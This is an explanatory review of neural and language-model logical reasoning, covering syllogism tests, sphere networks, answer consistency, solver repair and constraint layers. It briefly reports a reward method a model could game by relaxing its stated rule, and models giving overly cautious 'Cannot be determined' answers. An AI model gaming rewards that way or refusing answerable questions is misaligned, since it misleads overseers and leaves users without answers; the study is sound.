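A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion about three classes of things. Each of the three statements has one of four forms, which gives 64 combinations. Each premise can also name its two classes in either order, which brings the total to 256. Only 24 of these are valid, and nine of those depend on the classes having members. For example, "all Y are X" and "all Y are Z" entail "some X are Z" only if there is at least one Y.

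Circles can represent the classes. Let d be the distance between the centres of circles X and Y, and r the radius of each.

| Statement | Position of the circles | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| All X are Y | X lies inside Y | d + r(X) ≤ r(Y) |
| No X are Y | X and Y are apart | d ≥ r(X) + r(Y) |
| Some X are Y | X and Y are not apart | d < r(X) + r(Y) |
| Some X are not Y | X does not lie inside Y | d + r(X) > r(Y) |

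Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Non-Zero Radius*, give this example: some Greeks are rich, no philosophers are rich, so some Greeks are not philosophers. In a counterexample, both premises would be true and the conclusion false, so all Greeks would be philosophers. If the philosophers and the rich are separate circles P and R, and the Greeks are a circle G inside P, then G is separate from R, which contradicts the first premise. This holds for every such arrangement, whatever the sizes of the circles. The centres of P and R are at least r(P) + r(R) apart, where r is the radius, and the centres of G and P are at most r(P) − r(G) apart. The centres of G and R are therefore at least r(R) + r(G) apart, so there is no counterexample and the syllogism is valid.

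One diagram is enough to refute an invalid syllogism. "All roses need water, all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" fails because separate circles for roses and flowers can both fit inside the circle for things that need water.

A small standard network can correctly classify all 256 syllogism forms as valid or invalid. Eight true-or-false inputs identify the form, two for each statement and two for the order of the classes in the premises. The construction with one hidden unit per true row needs only 24 hidden units. Representation is therefore not the obstacle, at least when the form of the argument has already been worked out from the text.

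### How GPT-5 explained its verdicts

Dong and colleagues define a network as reasoning at the symbolic level if it identifies every valid syllogism and constructs a counterexample to every invalid one, even for inputs unlike its training data. They tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano on all 256 syllogism forms in four wordings.

| Wording | GPT-5, correct verdict | and correct explanation | GPT-5-nano, correct verdict | and correct explanation |
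|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 99.6% | 93.4% | 97.7% | 62.5% |
| Pairs of joined words | 99.6% | 91.4% | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| Single letters | 98.0% | 92.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Long random strings | 100.0% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 86.7% |

The models had to decide whether the premises and the conclusion could all be true together, rather than whether the conclusion followed. Over the full set of forms, the two tasks are equivalent, because negating the conclusion of a valid form gives an incompatible one, and every incompatible form arises this way. The three statements are therefore incompatible in 24 forms and compatible in the other 232. A model that always answered "compatible" would score 90.6%, so the scores in the table are less impressive than they look.

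If the model judged the statements compatible, its explanation had to describe a diagram of circles that made them all true. The test followed the method in *Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2025), where a program checks whether such circles can exist and whether they support the verdict. In an earlier version of the test, described in *Sphere Neural Networks for Rational Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2024), models made three kinds of mistake. Some diagrams left out a relation between two circles. Some misrepresented a statement, for instance by drawing "no M are P" with P inside M. Others represented each statement correctly but combined positions that can't occur together. The GPT-5 results don't distinguish between these mistakes.

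A wrong diagram fails the symbolic-level standard, which requires real counterexamples. But it doesn't show how the model reached its verdict, because the model may not have used the diagram to decide. A program can easily catch such mistakes, just as it can check a proposed solution to a 3-SAT formula. The test is weakest on the 24 incompatible forms, which correspond to the valid syllogisms, because no diagram exists for them and the 2024 prompt asked only for the reply "cannot", without an argument.

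OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since released stronger models. The results had already appeared in January 2026, in the appendix to *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (Dong, Liò and colleagues, 2026). In the similar tests from 2025, the best share of correct verdicts with correct explanations was 46.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 82.4% for GPT-4o, compared with 93.4% for GPT-5. This trend isn't evidence of a ceiling, but it doesn't show that later models will reach 100%.

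### Believable conclusions

A syllogism's validity depends only on its form, but people tend to accept syllogisms whose conclusions they already believe. The syllogism about roses is tempting because roses are flowers. "All mammals can walk, all whales are mammals, so all whales can walk" is valid, even though it sounds wrong.

Language models have the same tendency. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models favoured plausible conclusions over implausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant belief bias in most of the models it tested.

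The GPT-5 results don't measure this bias directly, because they don't separate believable from unbelievable conclusions. They do show that wording matters. GPT-5-nano gave 90 correct verdicts with wrong diagrams when the syllogisms used ordinary words, but only 22 to 25 with each of the other three wordings. Its verdicts hardly changed, so a test of verdicts alone would have missed the effect. GPT-5, by contrast, drew its best diagrams for ordinary words. But its seven wrong verdicts were spread unevenly over the four wordings, so it must have given contradictory answers to some problems of the same form.

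A program that receives only the form of an argument can't have a belief bias. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating content from form, combines neural and symbolic methods. But if a language model translates the sentences into symbols, their content may still bias the translation.

### Euler Net and pictures of premises

Wang, Jamnik and Liò introduced Euler Net in 2018 to learn syllogisms from pictures. It receives two images, each showing a premise as two coloured circles. One colour appears in both images, and the network predicts how the other two circles can be related. Euler Net is a convolutional network, which applies the same inner products to every patch of an image. *Abstract Diagrammatic Reasoning with Multiplex Graph Networks* (2020) describes it as a simple design with no guarantee that it will handle diagrams with more circles.

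Euler Net was trained on 80,000 examples and scored 99.8% on 8,000 test problems from the standard data set. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when Dong and colleagues tested it on circles drawn with random positions and sizes. They then repeatedly added its errors to the training data and retrained it. Accuracy on newly generated images peaked at 97.8% after 19 rounds. The first score overstated what the network had learned, much as BERT's scores did on SimpleLogic, but the added training data removed most of the errors.

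The improved Euler Net still did badly on syllogisms built from WordNet, a database of English words and their categories. The problems paired valid conclusions with their negations, so guessing would score about 50%. It scored 76% overall, with perfect accuracy on eight of the 24 valid forms and between 50% and 83.3% on the rest.

One cause is that a picture can't express "some". If some X are Y, then X may lie inside Y, contain it or partly overlap it, but a picture can show only one of these. Dong and colleagues conclude that training data made from such pictures can't distinguish all the valid forms. The defect is in the input, so it would also affect a hand-written program given the same pictures. Listing the permitted positions in the input would remove it without changing how the network learns.

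Further training can also make a network worse at tasks it has already learned. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, Dong and colleagues retrained Euler Net on a different inference, that a grape in one of two jars must be in the second if it isn't in the first. The network reached 100% on this task, but its accuracy on ordinary syllogisms dropped to 6.25%. A common remedy is to keep old problems in the training data. In the June experiments, Dong and colleagues included nine old examples for each new one.

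### The arguments against learning from data

Dong and colleagues also base their argument on softmax. After "all A are B, all B are C, therefore", a language model can correctly continue with either "all A are C" or "some A are C". Because softmax outputs add up to 1, the model can't give both continuations a probability of 100%.

But these probabilities describe what the model will write next, not the model's confidence that each statement follows. A model might continue with "all" 90% of the time and "some" 10% of the time even though both are valid. If asked about each conclusion separately, it can answer "yes" to both with a probability of 99.9%, because the two questions are different inputs. It can also write one conclusion and then the other. Another error in the argument is treating this softmax as the one in attention, which distributes weight over positions in the text, not possible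 next words.

Another argument is that learning to recognise objects conflicts with learning to deduce, because a good image recogniser fills in hidden parts of objects, whereas a deduction must not add anything to the premises. When Euler Net received two images that each contained only a green circle, it answered that the blue circle contained the red one. This error doesn't show that training had contradictory goals, because Euler Net had never seen images with one circle and nothing in its training determined the answer. Dong and colleagues later trained it to flag such images as invalid, and it reached 100% accuracy.

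They then tried half-circles, which the network sometimes completed and sometimes ignored. They argue that training can never cover every malformed input, because each new rule about what counts as a circle creates new borderline cases. Any system that reads images has this problem, and their own alternative avoids it only because it takes symbolic statements as input.

Dong and colleagues also argue that training stops at 100% accuracy and so can't progress from correct verdicts to symbolic-level reasoning. But training usually minimises a graded error, such as −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. If a model gives every correct verdict a probability of 0.6, its accuracy is already 100% but its error is 0.51 per problem. Raising the probability to 0.99 reduces the error to 0.01, so the model can keep learning after its accuracy reaches 100%. Training could also reward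 correct diagrams, where GPT-5 was far from perfect. And GPT-5's perfect score came from a test after its training, so it can't have ended that training.

Their remaining point, that no finite test can prove a system will be right on an unlimited range of inputs, is correct. A model that errs independently on 1% of problems still has about an 8% chance of getting 256 in a row right. Testing every form doesn't remove the doubt, because each form has endless possible wordings. The same is true of any program that people have tested but not proved correct, whether or not it learned from data. Proofs about trained networks are also possible, so the need for a proof doesn't rule out learning.

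### Sphere neural networks

The alternative that Dong and colleagues propose searches for a counterexample by moving spheres. Dong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Syllogism with Euler Neural-Networks*, had already represented classes as balls. In a sphere neural network, each class has a centre and a radius greater than zero, and each statement has an error that is 0 exactly when the spheres are in the right position. For "all X are Y", the error is

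max(0, d + r(X) − r(Y)).

To test a syllogism, the network tries to reduce the errors for the two premises and the negated conclusion to 0. It starts with three identical spheres, fixes one and adjusts the other two to fit it. It then adjusts one of those two to fit the other, while keeping its relation to the fixed sphere. A built-in map lists which relative positions are neighbours. For example, two separate spheres have to overlap before one can lie inside the other. The network needs no training data.

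An unlucky early choice can stop the search from satisfying every statement. Suppose the target is "some X are not Y", "all Y are Z" and "no X are Z". If the network satisfies the first statement by making X and Y partly overlap, then any Z that contains Y will also overlap X, which violates the third. The network therefore starts again with the sphere for Z fixed instead, and places X outside it and Y inside it, which satisfies all three statements.

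Dong and colleagues proved in 2024 that one restart is always enough. If the second attempt also fails, no counterexample exists and the syllogism is valid. They call this deciding in one epoch, but an epoch here includes many small movements of the spheres. In the 2025 experiments, the network judged all 256 forms correctly in each of nine spaces with different numbers of dimensions. It took an average of 17.7 seconds to confirm a valid syllogism and 3.5 seconds to refute an invalid one.

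Checking against a list of the 24 valid forms would be much faster, but lists become impractical for longer arguments. A chain of 12 classes has 2³⁵ forms, or about 34 billion. Dong and colleagues proved that the sphere method also works for these chains, and that the work grows in proportion to the chain's length. The method correctly classified all 1,200 test chains of 3 to 12 classes, while GPT-4o scored between 89% and 96%, depending on the length.

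The method can also check language models' answers, although the models don't always improve much with the feedback. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o received feedback from the network when its verdict or diagram was wrong and could try again. After up to ten rounds, the share of correct verdicts with correct diagrams had risen only from 82.4% to 85.2%.

In *Non-Zero Radius*, Dong and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks reason poorly because vectors are spheres with a radius of zero. But a radius is just one more number, and the sphere network itself stores each sphere as a vector with an extra entry. Standard layers can use that entry too. On a line, a sphere is an interval with centre c and radius r, and the error for "all X are Y" is

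ReLU(ReLU(c(X) − c(Y)) + ReLU(c(Y) − c(X)) + r(X) − r(Y)).

Two standard layers compute this exactly, and three intervals are enough to draw a counterexample to any invalid syllogism. The sphere network's reliability comes from its search procedure and the proof about that procedure, not from having a radius.

### What the sphere guarantee covers

The proof covers statements of the four syllogistic forms about non-empty classes, as long as the premises form a chain and the conclusion links its two ends. It also depends on where the spheres start. When Dong and colleagues started from random spheres, the network failed on one form of syllogism, in which the statements are compatible only if all three spheres coincide exactly. Small movements rarely produce an exact match, so the network wrongly reported a contradiction.

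For statements that don't form a chain, the absence of a diagram no longer proves a contradiction. For example, it is consistent to say that no two of five classes share a member and that, for each pair of them, a further class overlaps only those two. Circles in a plane can't represent these statements, because such a drawing would give a way to join each of five points to every other without any lines crossing, which is impossible.

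Dong and colleagues extended the method to 16 further patterns of inference by drawing circles on the surface of a sphere, where the region outside a circle is also a circle and can represent "not". The network judged all 640 test cases correctly. However, it treats "all F are G or H" as "all F are G, or all F are H", which is a stronger statement. The two are equivalent for a single object, such as a grape in one of two jars, but not for classes in general. Given "all whole numbers are even or odd" and "some whole numbers are not even", the network would conclude that all whole numbers are odd, because its search for a diagram would work correctly but start from the mistranslated premise.

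## Contradictions between a model's answers

GPT-5 judged some forms of syllogism correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Two such verdicts can't both be right. Logical consistency is a property of a set of answers, so a test can detect this contradiction without an answer key. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model whose three answers can't all be true. It answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?"

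### Five common tests

| Relation | Example | The answers conflict if the model |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog" | accepts both or rejects both |
| Contraposition | "If it is raining, the ground is wet" and "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining" | accepts one and rejects the other |
| Transitivity | "A golden retriever is a dog", "Every dog is a mammal" and "A golden retriever is a mammal" | accepts the first two and rejects the third |
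| Reversed relation | "Ana is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Ana's child" | accepts one and rejects the other |
| Paraphrase | "Are cats mammals?" and "Is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?" | gives different answers |

Some of these tests are easier to pass by luck than others. Three random yes-or-no answers violate transitivity one time in eight, while random answers to a statement and its negation conflict half the time. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) rates how demanding each test is, giving transitivity 0.193 and negation 1. These ratings equal −log₂ of the probability that random answers pass, which is 7/8 for transitivity and 1/2 for negation.

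### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to answer questions that give B and ask for A. They called this the reversal curse. In one of their tests, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity in only 33%.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the phrase "B is A" can mislead, because swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid conclusion. For example, "a dog is an animal" doesn't imply "an animal is a dog". A fair test uses a pair of inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of".

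A model that answers "I don't know" to the reversed question hasn't contradicted itself, so the reversal curse is closer to incompleteness than to inconsistency. Berglund and colleagues also found that models could draw the reverse conclusion when the original fact was in the prompt, so the models had trouble retrieving a fact learned in training, not making the inference.

Later experiments support this reading. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tests whether the cause is a failure to understand inverse relations or a bias from learning to predict text from left to right. It finds that the cause is the order of the text, and that training on both orders makes accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order, also suffer less from the reversal curse. They usually have the same kinds of layers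 as other language models, so the inner products are not the cause.

### From errors to contradictions

If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that a hundred answers are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An error doesn't always cause a contradiction, though. If the hundred questions are logically unrelated, any combination of answers is consistent.

Suppose instead that the questions are fifty statements and their negations. A pair conflicts when exactly one of its two answers is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.98%. The chance that none of the fifty pairs conflicts is again about 37%. Correlated errors can change both figures a great deal, even though each answer is still right 99% of the time:

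| How the errors fall | All 100 answers right | No pair conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Always on both answers in a pair | 60.5% | 100% |
| Never on both answers in a pair | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| On all 100 answers at once | 99% | 100% |
| On exactly one answer in every hundred | 0% | 0% |

(The second and third rows assume that different pairs are independent.) A model that has learned a false fact and applies it everywhere makes errors of the second kind, so it is wrong but doesn't contradict itself. Errors that depend on the wording are more likely to affect only one of the two answers.

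### Reworded logic problems

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) measured how much a question's wording affects a language model's answers. They wrote 350 questions in seven categories, such as syllogisms and stacked negations, and reformulated each question in four ways. One base question gives the premises "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "It is raining", and asks whether the ground is wet. The first reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive. The second asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The third asks whether the ground is not wet, which changes the right answer to no. The fourth uses the passive voice.

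The table gives results in per cent. The last two columns show how often the model answered both the base question and that reformulation correctly.

| Model | Base question right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
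| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 |

Gu and Chen call a family of questions consistent only if all five answers are correct. This is stricter than requiring the answers to agree with one another, since five wrong answers that agree would fail.

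If every version were as easy as the base question and errors were independent, GPT-5.4-mini would get all five right in 94.6% of families. The actual figure was 60.3%, so independent errors at that rate can't explain the gap. Some reformulations were harder for the model. It was right on 98.7% of the passive versions and had the most trouble with the contrapositive. That label is loose, because it also covers questions like "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 93.2%, and the actual figure was higher, which suggests that its few errors tended to fall in the same families.

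High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's share of fully correct families from 50% to 94% for stacked negations but lowered it from 92% to 20% for questions about "all" and "some". In that category the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. Gu and Chen count all 119 answers as wrong and attribute them to excessive caution, but some may have been defensible if the model allowed for classes without members. Prompting the models to think step by step made almost no difference.

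*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy also differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written with a prefix or the word "not".

### Paraphrases and repeated questions

Models now handle plain paraphrases well. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares nine models with human survey respondents. People gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time, one model, Scout, about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Scout also agreed with opposing statements on a personality questionnaire more often than people did, so a model that answers paraphrased questions consistently may still contradict itself on opposing statements.

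A model can give conflicting answers even to the same question, because the surrounding program usually samples tokens at random. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 real questions to five models ten times each and automatically measured whether the answers entailed one another. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of the questions consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4% and Claude 4.7 92.2%. In one run, Claude stated that HTTPS, the protocol for secure web pages, guarantees both encryption and domain validation, and in another run that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers had received high marks for quality.

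A model can also contradict its own answers when it judges them. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested this on 3,951 cases with ten models. Gemini 3 and GPT-4o agreed with their own answers almost perfectly on several tests of how concepts relate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less consistent on closely related tests.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

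| Requirement | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four tries, by family | 100% |
| Right consistently across repeats and variants | 85.8% on average, from 80.5% to 92.4% |

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 92.4%. The lowest score across twelve representative models was 18.6%.

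Five independent answers at 97% accuracy would all be right about 86% of the time. The drop for the best models is therefore expected even if they handle the variants as well as the original questions. It shows that a model can be capable of a task and still sometimes get it wrong.

Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the failures have little to do with logic. Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs starts from a false premise, which better deduction wouldn't correct. Kelly and colleagues also chose their starting questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had failed them at least once in four tries, so the scores don't give the error rate for easy questions in general.

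### Repair by a solver

A separate program can look for contradictions in a model's answers and change some of the answers. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) attaches a penalty to every answer and every rule. A solver then finds the truth values with the smallest total penalty by solving a weighted version of the satisfiability problem.

In their example, the model labels "a poodle is a dog" true with a confidence of 0.9, and the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. Suppose the model also labels "a poodle has a tail" false with a confidence of 0.6. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, which carries a penalty of 0.8. Changing the first answer carries a penalty of 0.9, and changing the second carries a penalty of only 0.6, so the solver changes the answer about the tail.

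People had to collect those rules. Mitchell and colleagues replaced them with a second network that estimates whether one answer entails or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, gives each combination of answers a score, which is the product of

- p/(1 − p) for every chosen answer, where p is the model's probability for it
- 1 − q for every violated relation, where q is the second network's confidence in that relation.

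In one published example, a model names Tbilisi as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose its probabilities are 55% for Tbilisi and 45% for Kabul on the first question, and 80% for Tbilisi and 20% for Batumi on the second. Each pair of answers is scored by multiplying their odds. If a second network, which checks for contradictions, is 90% confident that the two Tbilisi answers conflict, that pair's score is also multiplied by 0.1, giving 1.22 × 4 × 0.1, or 0.49. Kabul and Tbilisi score 0.82 × 4, or 3.27, the highest of the four combinations.

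Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on 12,636 facts about 85 animals and plants. It raised consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers obey, from 83.5% to 92.0%. A rule applies if the model accepts its condition. F1, an accuracy measure that combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true facts that receive a yes, rose from 83.1% to 91.4%. Using the collected rules instead of the estimates made the answers more consistent (93.4%) but less accurate (an F1 of 86.2%).

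Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the model itself supply the rules. The model accepted both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, and it was more confident about spiders. The system asked the model for reasons, checked whether it accepted each one, and added the negation of every statement. This produced more than 350 statements per question on average, enough for the solver to find conflicts among them, and in this example it rejected the claim about spiders. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points on three sets of questions, and accuracy did not fall.

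A solver can repair only the conflicts that its rules reveal, and several confident errors can outweigh one correct answer. If penalties are finite, the solver may also leave a contradiction in place because removing it would incur a larger penalty. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. When a new answer conflicts with earlier ones about the same case, the language model proposes a change, and the system accepts it only if a solver confirms that all the answers can be true together. The system prioritizes repairs that retract the fewest earlier answers.

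### Training that penalises contradictions

Researchers can instead train a model to give more consistent answers. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) add up the probabilities of all truth assignments that satisfy a rule and use the negative logarithm of the total as the training loss.

Calanzone and colleagues use the rule that a daffodil is mortal if it is a flower. The only assignment that violates it is one where the daffodil is a flower but not mortal. If the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.9 and "mortal" 0.4, and the calculation treats the two as independent, the violation has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.46, and the error is −ln 0.46, or 0.78. Raising "mortal" to 0.95 reduces the error to 0.05. But lowering "flower" to 0.05 reduces it to 0.03, so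 the model could also satisfy the rule with a false answer, that daffodils are not flowers. To prevent this, they add known facts to the rules, so that only assignments where those facts are true count as satisfying them.

A model with 770 million parameters was trained on facts about seven entities and tested on the same 85 animals and plants as ConCoRD.

| Method | Consistency | F1 |
|---|---|---|
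| No further training | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on the conditions of rules | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Training with the rule penalty | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Ordinary training failed because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to reject nearly everything. It still scored 0.72 on consistency, but consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. A model that rejected every statement would break no rules, because no rule's condition would apply. When the training data covered 75% of the facts, including conclusions, ordinary training and the rule penalty both scored 0.98. The tests used new entities but the same rules as training, so they don't show whether the model would follow new rules.

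Newer methods use reinforcement learning. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the rules it states correctly predict its behaviour. If a model's stated rule predicts a refusal but the model complies, it can earn the reward either by starting to refuse or by relaxing the rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains models that judge cases against several rules, and rewards them when their overall verdict is consistent with separate verdicts on each rule. Ordinary training on consistent examples had generalised poorly to new cases.

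A penalty makes contradictions less likely but doesn't exclude them, whereas some layers can't violate certain constraints whatever their weights.

### The preface paradox

Full consistency may be the wrong standard for a reasoner with uncertain beliefs. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has checked every statement in their own book and believes each one. The author also knows that careful books usually contain mistakes, so they write in the preface that this one surely does too. All these beliefs seem reasonable, but they can't all be true.

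If a language model makes a hundred independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. The model could reasonably accept each claim and also accept that at least one is wrong. These beliefs are inconsistent, but to make them consistent, the model would have to deny that it has made a mistake or give up a claim that is 99% likely to be true. A solver that looks for the most probable set of truth values would mark all hundred claims as true, although there is only a 37% chance that they all are.

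One reply is to assign probabilities to claims instead of simply accepting them. Giving each claim 99% and the existence of a mistake 63% is consistent. The rules of probability determine which contradictions uncertainty can justify. If n statements can't all be true, at most n − 1 of them are true in any possible situation, so their probabilities add up to at most n − 1 and average at most (n − 1)/n. This limit is 50% for a statement and its negation, 67% for the three answers about the sparrow, and 99% for the hundred claims and the preface.

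A reasoner that accepts only statements that are at least 90% likely can thus contradict itself only across ten or more statements, so the paradox does not justify a model that confidently accepts both a statement and its negation. It is a reason not to demand full consistency from hundreds of uncertain answers. Deduction from such answers is also limited, because a valid argument from a hundred premises, each 99% likely, can have a conclusion that is probably false.

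Another way to handle contradictory answers is to change the logic. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a program that used a model's conflicting answers as premises could derive anything. Paraconsistent logics do not allow this inference. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a language model to supply the truth values for such a logic while keeping the logic sound and complete. Their system assesses the evidence for and against each statement separately and abstains when the results conflict or are uncertain. This improved the F1 score by about six percentage points on two sets of factual questions, but the system answered fewer of them.

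## Layers built to obey logical constraints

A constraint layer is the last layer of an otherwise ordinary network. It assigns a probability of exactly 0 to every output that breaks a stated rule, whatever the network's weights. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) showed in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* how to build one for any rule of propositional logic that is not too complex to process.

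### Removing forbidden outputs

Suppose an image classifier has to decide whether a picture shows a cat and whether it shows an animal, under the rule that every cat is an animal. An ordinary output layer has one sigmoid unit per label and treats the labels as independent. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "animal" 0.4, and a label counts as true above 0.5, the classifier labels the picture as a cat but not as an animal.

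A semantic probabilistic layer assigns probabilities to complete outputs instead of separate labels:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input, y is a complete set of labels and q is the probability of y before the rule applies. The factor c is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z(x) is the sum of q · c over all possible y, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

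| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, animal | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Cat, not an animal | 0.42 | 0 |
| Not a cat, animal | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Not a cat, not an animal | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The three permitted outputs have a total probability of 0.58, so "cat and animal" has the highest probability, at 0.28/0.58, or 0.48. The factor c contains no learned weights, so its structure guarantees that training cannot change its 0.

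The guarantee holds only if the layer chooses between complete outputs. After the correction, "cat" has a probability of 0.48 and "animal" 0.69, so judging each label separately would give "animal, not a cat", the least likely of the permitted outputs. With other rules, judging labels separately could even give a forbidden output. For example, if exactly one of three labels must be true and each has a probability of one third, it would reject all three.

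Calanzone and colleagues used the same total in their training penalty, but a constraint layer applies the rule to every prediction, including those made after training.

Ordinary ReLU units are enough for this rule because they can compute a maximum. Replacing the value for "animal" with the larger of the two values, here 0.7, ensures that it never falls below the value for "cat". Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz used this method in 2020 for hierarchies of labels. The weights of the ReLU units that compute the maximum must stay fixed while the rest of the network trains.

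### Compiling the rule into a circuit

Listing every complete output to find Z is impractical when there are many labels, so Ahmed and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit of sums and products. If c and a now stand for the probabilities of "cat" and "animal", the circuit for the example computes

Z = a · (c + (1 − c)) + (1 − a) · (1 − c).

If a network assigns independent probabilities of 0.4 to "animal" and 0.7 to "cat", a layer can enforce the constraint that every cat is an animal by counting only the permitted outputs. An animal may or may not be a cat, so the "animal" branch contributes 0.4 × (0.7 + 0.3), or 0.4. Something that isn't an animal can't be a cat, so the other branch contributes 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. The permitted outputs therefore have a total probability of 0.58. Taking the maximum instead of the sum at each step gives 0.28, the probability of the most likely permitted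 output, "animal and cat", before dividing by 0.58 to make the permitted probabilities sum to 1.

The circuit saves far more computation when there are more labels. With 20 kinds of animal instead of one, the rule permits 1,048,577 outputs, but the circuit still has two branches. Each branch is a product of 21 factors, one for each kind of animal and one for "animal".

For the arithmetic to work, the factors of a product must concern different labels, and the branches of a sum must not overlap. These conditions are easy to violate. In a worked example with cats and dogs, Ahmed and colleagues add the branch "cat, with or without a dog" to the branch "dog, with or without a cat". Read as arithmetic, this counts a picture of both animals twice. The last step, as written, also combines "neither cat nor dog" only with "not an animal", which would forbid a picture of a horse. In their experiments,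 they used existing software to compile the rules into circuits. The guarantee applies to the rule the circuit encodes, so it depends on a correct compiler.

The learned weights can also go directly on the circuit's branches. In the cat example, the network would then output 0.69 for the "animal" branch and 0.70 for "cat" within that branch. The forbidden output has no branch. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes such circuits as neural networks with restrictions on their structure. The restrictions keep exact calculations fast but limit the choice of designs.

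### Results with and without the constraint

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on three tasks with strict rules. In the first, the network had to find the shortest path between two points of a 4-by-4 grid with missing links. In the second, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. In the third, it had to find the route with the lowest total weight across a 12-by-12 map from the game *Warcraft II*. The table shows the percentage of outputs that obeyed the rules and the percentage that were completely right.

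| Output layer | Grid: valid | Grid: right | Sushi: valid | Sushi: right | Map: valid | Map: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| Ordinary, trained with a rule penalty | 75.2 | 28.5 | 69.8 | 15.0 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100 | 37.6 | 100 | 20.8 | 100 | 78.2 |

The constraint improved accuracy on every task because an output that breaks the rules can't be correct. But 79% of the sushi rankings followed the rules and were still wrong.

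Ahmed and colleagues compared their semantic probabilistic layer with Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's layer on 12 tasks with hierarchies of labels. Both layers always obeyed the hierarchy. The semantic probabilistic layer got more outputs completely right on 11 of the tasks, for example 58.7% instead of 48.2% when classifying microscopic algae. On the remaining task, about gene functions, both got only about 2% completely right.

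### Larger constraints and newer layers

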